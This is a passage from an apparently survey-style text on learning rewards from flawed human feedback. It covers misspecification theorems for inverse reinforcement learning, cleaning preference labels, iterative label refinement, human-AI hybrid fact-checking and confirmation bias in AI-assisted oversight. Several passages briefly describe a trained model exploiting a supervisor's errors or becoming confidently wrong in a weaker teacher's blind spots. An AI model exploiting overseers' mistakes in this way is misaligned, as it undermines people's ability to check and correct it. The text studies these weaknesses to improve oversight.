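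Suppose A is better than B by 1, and a Bradley-Terry learner is limited to gaps between −2 and 2, which makes c about 0.105. If raters lean towards B by 0.5, they choose A 62 per cent of the time instead of the 73 per cent expected without bias. The divergence is 0.028, so the error can be at most √(2 × 0.028 / 0.105) = 0.73. The actual error is 0.5, and the learner still ranks A first. If raters lean towards B by 2, as the faulty judges do, the divergence is 0.46 and the bound rises to 3. This bound is loose enough to allow the learner's actual estimate, which puts B ahead by 1. The theorem therefore guarantees little when the bias is strong enough to reverse the majority.

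Log-concavity also fails in some ordinary cases. It requires that once an action becomes less likely as the reward parameter rises, it never becomes more likely again. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A learner that sees someone move up has two ranges to choose from, and a small error in its model of the person could make it choose the wrong one.

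Even the 10 per cent allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues used breaks the condition. Under that model every label has at least a 5 per cent probability, so the curve bends the other way for labels that contradict a reward gap of more than about 1.5. Models that mix several kinds of error can break the condition for the same reason. A more realistic error model may therefore fit people better but lose this guarantee.

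*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyzes learning from comparisons when the learner cannot fully observe the situation and has to estimate it. It splits the error in the learned reward into one part from limited data and another from mistakes in those estimates. More comparisons reduce the first part, but reducing the second requires a better model of the situation.

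### A test with human players

Hong and colleagues tested their theory on simulated biases and then on people playing Lunar Lander. The only unknown in the reward was the landing pad's horizontal position. They collected games from ten people and trained a network to imitate the pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre.

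The learner began by assuming near-perfect play. The researchers then changed its model in steps, mixing in more of the imitated human behaviour each time. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model approached the players' real behaviour. A small remaining mismatch did not cause a large error in any of the three versions of the game.

This test is valuable because the behaviour came from people and the researchers knew the true reward, which is a rare combination. But they improved the model by blending in the correct one, which moves it steadily towards the truth. Researchers who replace one theory of human error with another may not make such steady progress. Locating a landing pad is also much easier than inferring what people want from a chatbot.

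### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which mismatches between a person's assumed and actual behaviour still let a learner with unlimited data find a reward with the right optimal policies. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model can do this whatever the exact shape of the noise, provided that in every situation the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions more often than any others. If the only mistake is a wrong β that applies throughout, the learned reward even ranks all policies correctly. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour does not have this tolerance for mismatches.

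Careless people usually meet this condition because they still choose the best option most often, but people who share a strong bias towards a worse option don't meet it. Any pattern of errors that breaks the condition makes the Boltzmann learner get the optimal policies wrong for at least one true reward.

The guarantee also fails if the learner is wrong about the discount factor γ or about what actions do. The 2022 paper says that nearly correct values would presumably give similar policies, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that this is not guaranteed. They use a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 when the rewards are unrelated. If the assumed γ is wrong by any amount, then in almost any environment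 the learned reward can be about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward.

For example, a person can go straight to the goal for a reward of 0, or go through a halfway point for a reward of 1 on the first step and 0 on the second. The person discounts by 0.95 per step, but the learner assumes 0.94. From the person's behaviour, the learner infers that the longer route is better by 1. A reward of 189 on the first step and −200 on the second also fits, because 189 − 0.94 × 200 = 1. With the correct discount factor, however, this reward makes the longer route worth 189 − 0.95 × 200 = −1, so a robot that optimises it will take the direct route. (A robot that also used 0.94 would choose correctly here, because the two mistakes cancel out.) A smaller error in the discount factor needs larger rewards to have the same effect, but the theorem sets no limit on their size.

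False beliefs about the effects of actions cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where a move right goes straight, drifts up or drifts down with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes, and another gives −1 for going straight and 2 for drifting either way. Both average 1, so someone who believes the grid is slippery will act the same way under either. If the grid is not slippery, a robot that moves right always goes straight, and gets 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

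Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model, including Boltzmann's, is robust to all small errors in the predicted choice probabilities. Someone who prefers A by 0.01 chooses it 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone who prefers B by 0.01 chooses A 49.75 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the model can therefore lead to inferring the opposite of a person's true reward. Skalse and Abate do not find this case very worrying, because such weak preferences are unlikely. But considering only large rewards does not solve the problem, since a large reward may consist almost entirely of parts that cancel out, like the 189 and −200 above.

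### Why the conclusions differ

The two groups' findings are compatible because they measure different things. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between reward parameters. By that measure, confusing someone who prefers A by 0.01 with someone who prefers B by 0.01 produces an error of only 0.02², or 0.0004. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be tiny for two rewards that rank every policy in opposite orders, and huge for two that rank them identically but differ in scale. Their own measure ignores scale, so it treats confusing these two nearly indifferent people as a total reversal of preferences.

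Hong and colleagues' positive result concerns the average error over datasets for the person's actual reward, whereas Skalse and Abate's theorems concern the worst case, in which a single pair of rewards is enough to defeat a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a learner could still be right for most rewards.

The most important difference is how much the learner knows about the reward in advance. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, and in their experiments the learner had to estimate a single number. Suppose the learner knows that only the second step of the two-step route gives a reward, and has to estimate its size. If the true reward is 1, the person values the route at 0.95, and the learner estimates 0.95 / 0.94, or about 1.01. The same mistake that reversed the choice of route now causes an error of about 1 per cent. Chan and colleagues found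 that assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength often helped, but their problem was similarly restricted, with 64 candidate rewards.

Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards can remove their counterexamples, if the true reward is among those left. The restriction is another normative assumption, and a wrong one would exclude the true reward. It also does not remove every difficulty, since the ambiguity Lang and colleagues describe can remain even when the learner knows the overseer's beliefs exactly.

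A chatbot's reward model resembles the unrestricted case because it is a large neural network that can represent a very wide range of rewards. But raters usually compare finished answers, which involve no discounting or movement between states, so the theorems about discount factors and dynamics matter mainly for demonstrations and for long tasks with many steps. For those, Skalse and Abate recommend inspecting learned rewards and combining demonstrations with other sources of data. In the two-step route example, asking the person whether the second step carries a penalty of 200 would be enough to reject the false reward.

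## Reducing errors by their cause

A developer who knows why overseers err can use that knowledge to prevent or repair the errors before fitting a reward, instead of building it into the error model. For example, the white lines in the robot hand videos helped raters judge depth. If this works, a simple error model may be good enough, because fewer labels are wrong.

### Cleaning labels by their source

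Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, tried to repair Anthropic's existing dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They had eight public reward models score both answers in every pair, and counted how many models agreed with the human label. All eight agreed with 37 per cent of the labels, four to seven agreed with another 37 per cent, one to three with 19 per cent, and none with 7 per cent.

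The researchers then took 40 pairs from each of these groups and asked three new annotators to judge them and explain their reasoning. Unlike the original raters, the annotators could answer that both responses were good or both were bad. From the results, the researchers identified six sources of unreliability:

- The rater chose an answer that is clearly worse.
- The best answer depends on the user's tastes, as with travel tips.
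- People value different qualities, such as a direct answer or a helpful follow-up question.
- People see the same fault but disagree about how serious it is.
- Both answers are harmful.
- Both answers are false or irrelevant.

This list doesn't separate ignorance, misperception and misinterpretation, any of which could lead a rater to choose a clearly worse answer. The last two sources on the list are faults in the pair itself, which forced raters to choose between two bad answers.

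Clear mistakes were most common where no reward model agreed with the label. They accounted for 64 per cent of the cases in that group where the new annotators also rejected the label. Pairs with two bad answers were common among harmlessness comparisons that had only a few votes. Yeh and colleagues turned these findings into a cleaning rule:

| Reward models agreeing with the label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
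|---|---|---|
| None | Flip the label | Flip the label |
| One to three | Keep | Remove |
| Four or more | Keep | Keep |

The rule flips about 7 per cent of the labels and removes about 8 per cent of the pairs. The researchers trained one language model with DPO on the cleaned data and another on the original data, and GPT-4o judged their answers to 100 prompts. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77 per cent of the time, more than with any of ten other cleaning methods. With three other training algorithms, it won or tied 71 to 73 per cent of the time. Because ties count as successes, a model would score above 50 per cent against an equally good one if some comparisons were tied.

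### Did the source matter?

Four of the ten baselines used the same committee but ignored the source of the error. The others relied on a single reward model, on GPT-4o, or on models trained only on the dataset being cleaned. Yeh and colleagues also had a ninth reward model score answers to the full set of test prompts:

| Which labels the method treats as wrong | Average reward if removed | Average reward if flipped |
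|---|---|---|
| No committee member agrees | 5.49 | 6.00 |
| At most three members agree | 7.14 | 7.40 |
| A single reward model disagrees | 7.22 | 6.96 |
| GPT-4o disagrees | 6.53 | 5.86 |
| Lowest 10% by models trained on the same data | 5.80 | 5.41 |

The original data scored 5.30, and cleaning by source scored 7.32. Flipping every label with at most three votes did slightly better than cleaning by source.

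Cleaning by source differs from flipping the labels with no votes only in that it also removes the harmlessness pairs with one to three votes. Removing them raised the score from 6.00 to 7.32. But flipping them instead, together with similar helpfulness pairs, worked just as well, even though flipping a label cannot fix a pair in which both answers are bad. The experiment is good evidence that cleaning helps, but not that it helps to treat the sources separately.

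Uniform filtering also did well in a larger comparison. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, though none cleaned by source. Removing every pair whose label disagreed with a majority of six reward models gave the highest average reward on all four. On Anthropic's data, removing these pairs gave 7.3 and flipping their labels gave 7.0. On a safety dataset, removal gave 8.5, no cleaning gave 6.3, and flipping gave 3.2.

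The cause of the errors helps explain why removing pairs is safer than flipping their labels. When Yeh and Li read 50 rejected pairs from one dataset, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product details. Neither answer to such a prompt is worth learning from. Some of the other rejected labels were correct, so flipping them added errors. On that dataset, 8 of the 13 cleaning methods led to a lower average reward than leaving the data alone.

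A committee of reward models can also repeat the raters' mistakes. At least five of the eight models in the 2024 study were trained partly on the dataset they were used to check. In the earlier example, 59 per cent of the labels favoured the polished but wrong answer. Reward models trained on those labels would also score that answer higher, so they would count the correct 41 per cent of labels as errors. Flipping those labels would leave every label favouring the wrong answer, and a ninth reward model with the same bias would score the result as an improvement. The new annotators were a more independent check, but only for mistakes they could recognise themselves.

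### Refining the demonstrations

Language models usually learn from written demonstrations before developers train them on comparisons. Ye and colleagues propose using the comparisons to repair the demonstrations instead of optimising the model on them directly. Each round of their method, iterative label refinement, has four steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
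2. Have each model answer the prompts from the other half, so that it cannot repeat mistakes it has memorised.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration, and replace the demonstration if the new answer wins. A limit, usually 15 per cent of the dataset, keeps the changes gradual.
4. Train a fresh model on the revised demonstrations.

The method relies on the finding that models trained on faulty demonstrations were more accurate than the demonstrations. Suppose the new answer would correct a mistake on 15 per cent of prompts and introduce one on 10 per cent. Without the limit on replacements, a supervisor who picks the right answer 60 per cent of the time would add 9 points of accuracy by accepting corrections and lose 4 by accepting new mistakes. At these rates, refinement helps as long as the supervisor is right more than 40 per cent of the time. A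 supervisor who shared the preference for polish in the earlier example, and so picked the right answer only 27 per cent of the time, would lower the dataset's accuracy by about 3 points.

To simulate unreliable supervision, the researchers had a small language model write the demonstrations and make the comparisons for a larger one. They compared refinement against DPO and the two noise corrections described earlier, label smoothing and the unbiased loss. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics problems for a 7-billion-parameter model supervised by a 2-billion-parameter one.

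| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| DPO with the unbiased loss | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Here repairing the data worked better than modelling the errors as random flips. Ye and colleagues suggest that the random-flip corrections failed because the small model's mistakes were systematic. The experiment did not include an error model designed for those mistakes, so it doesn't show that repair beats modelling in general.

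DPO also had a problem that a better noise correction might not solve. When comparisons were unreliable, it needed a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model to avoid exploiting the supervisor's errors, but that penalty also prevented the large changes needed to unlearn the faulty demonstrations. Refinement avoids this by training a new model each round. It still needs the comparisons, because replacing demonstrations without consulting the supervisor made the models worse.

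The researchers then replaced the small model with people, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. One person explained "random forest" as a forest missing from maps, and another later replaced that explanation with a model's description of the machine learning method. Over two rounds, refinement improved the trained model more than DPO did. However, the results resembled those of the simulations with unreliable demonstrations and reliable comparisons, so they provide little evidence about supervisors who cannot tell which answer is better.

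Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* that a strong model can become confidently wrong in its weaker teacher's blind spots. In those cases, the supervisor may accept a wrong replacement or reject a correct one.

### Combining human and AI judges

If people and AI systems make different mistakes, a developer can give each item to whichever is likely to judge it better. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) call this hybridisation in *Human-AI Complementarity*, and also study rater assistance, in which an AI system helps a person judge.

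The task was to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater searched the web and gave a verdict on each sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. The AI rater was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, compared with 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of human raters.

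On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, however, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI only 60.5 per cent. Having people judge these sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The gain is small because people judged only 15 per cent of the sentences, so their 11-point advantage added only 1.6 points overall. The researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences, so it may work less well on new ones.

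They then tested nine kinds of AI assistance, with different raters for each. Only one significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences, which was to show search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. The table shows why:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
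| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without assistance |

Unlike a verdict, evidence can fill a gap in a rater's knowledge without giving them a conclusion to copy. Combining hybridisation with this evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent.

Part of that last gain may have come from practice, because the researchers allowed people from earlier experiments to take part. In a later round, more experienced raters reached 90.3 per cent with hybridisation and no assistance. Evidence no longer helped them significantly, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer therefore cannot assume that a form of assistance will keep working.

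### Confirmation bias in assisted oversight

Assisted raters can look more accurate without getting better at finding an AI system's mistakes. In a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than unaided people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the conversations in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6).

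The researchers suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This improves accuracy as long as people know things the model does not, but it does not let them catch the model's mistakes on other questions. The number of messages is weak evidence for this explanation, because people may also send more messages about harder questions. The pattern did not appear in questions about long stories that people had no time to read.

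Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, using models that were right on 75 per cent of the questions. In the first, 192 people talked to the model before answering, and half of them also read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73 per cent of the time and the others 69 per cent, so neither group did better than the model alone.

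The arguments may still have helped people resist wrong answers. The extended version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that people who read the arguments were more accurate on questions the model had got wrong. This analysis was exploratory, and the same people's stated probabilities were less accurate overall.

The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received research questions written by GPT-4. This group was right 73 per cent of the time and the other group 74 per cent. Both would have done about as well by accepting GPT-4's answers. Experts thought that only 39 per cent of the research questions would lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

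In both groups, researching GPT-4's answers made people more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Many took the lack of contradicting evidence as confirmation. This is partly reasonable, but a person who weighed the evidence correctly would become less confident in wrong answers on average. Suppose a search finds a contradiction for 30 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones. If a person starts out 75 per cent confident, finding nothing should raise their confidence to 79 per cent, and finding a contradiction should lower it to 50 per cent. Their average confidence in wrong answers should fall to 71 per cent. If they dismiss the contradictions and stay at 75 per cent when they find one, that average rises to 78 per cent.

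These experiments tested simple forms of help for people without expertise, and other methods may work better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman et al. (2025) found that debate between AI systems improved people's judgements of claims about COVID-19 and climate change by 4 to 10 per cent compared with a single AI adviser. But in the fact-checking study, showing raters opposing AI arguments did not help. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any such method with an adviser that chooses which answer to defend, because simply trusting a good adviser is hard to outperform.

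### When prevention is enough

Prevention is preferable when an error is easy to remove, for example by fixing a display, clarifying a question, or letting raters answer "both are bad", as Yeh and colleagues recommend. They also suggest asking raters to recheck labels that conflict with every reward model's scores, which is safer than flipping the labels automatically. If working conditions contribute to the errors, the audits that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose could show what to change.

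In the earlier mixture of judges, only 30 per cent were sound, and a Bradley-Terry learner put the wrong answer ahead by 0.37. If the developer fixes the display and the question, 70 per cent become sound, and the same learner puts the correct answer ahead by 0.37. The developer can make these fixes without knowing which judges had which fault. The estimated gap is still below the true gap of 1 because some judges still lack the knowledge to judge the answers correctly.

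Preventing errors also adds information that an error model cannot recover. If no rater notices a fault, the labels contain no evidence of how bad raters would consider it. A better display or an expert's judgement can provide that evidence.

When nobody available can judge an item, however, developers cannot correct the label or measure whether assistance is making raters more accurate or just more trusting. Jain and colleagues, whose experiments depended on correct answers from high-quality human raters, expect such cases to become more common as AI systems improve. An error model can still stop the learner from treating approval of a proof that raters cannot check as evidence that the proof is correct. But even if the learner has correctly inferred how much people value correctness, it needs a way to determine whether the proof is correct.
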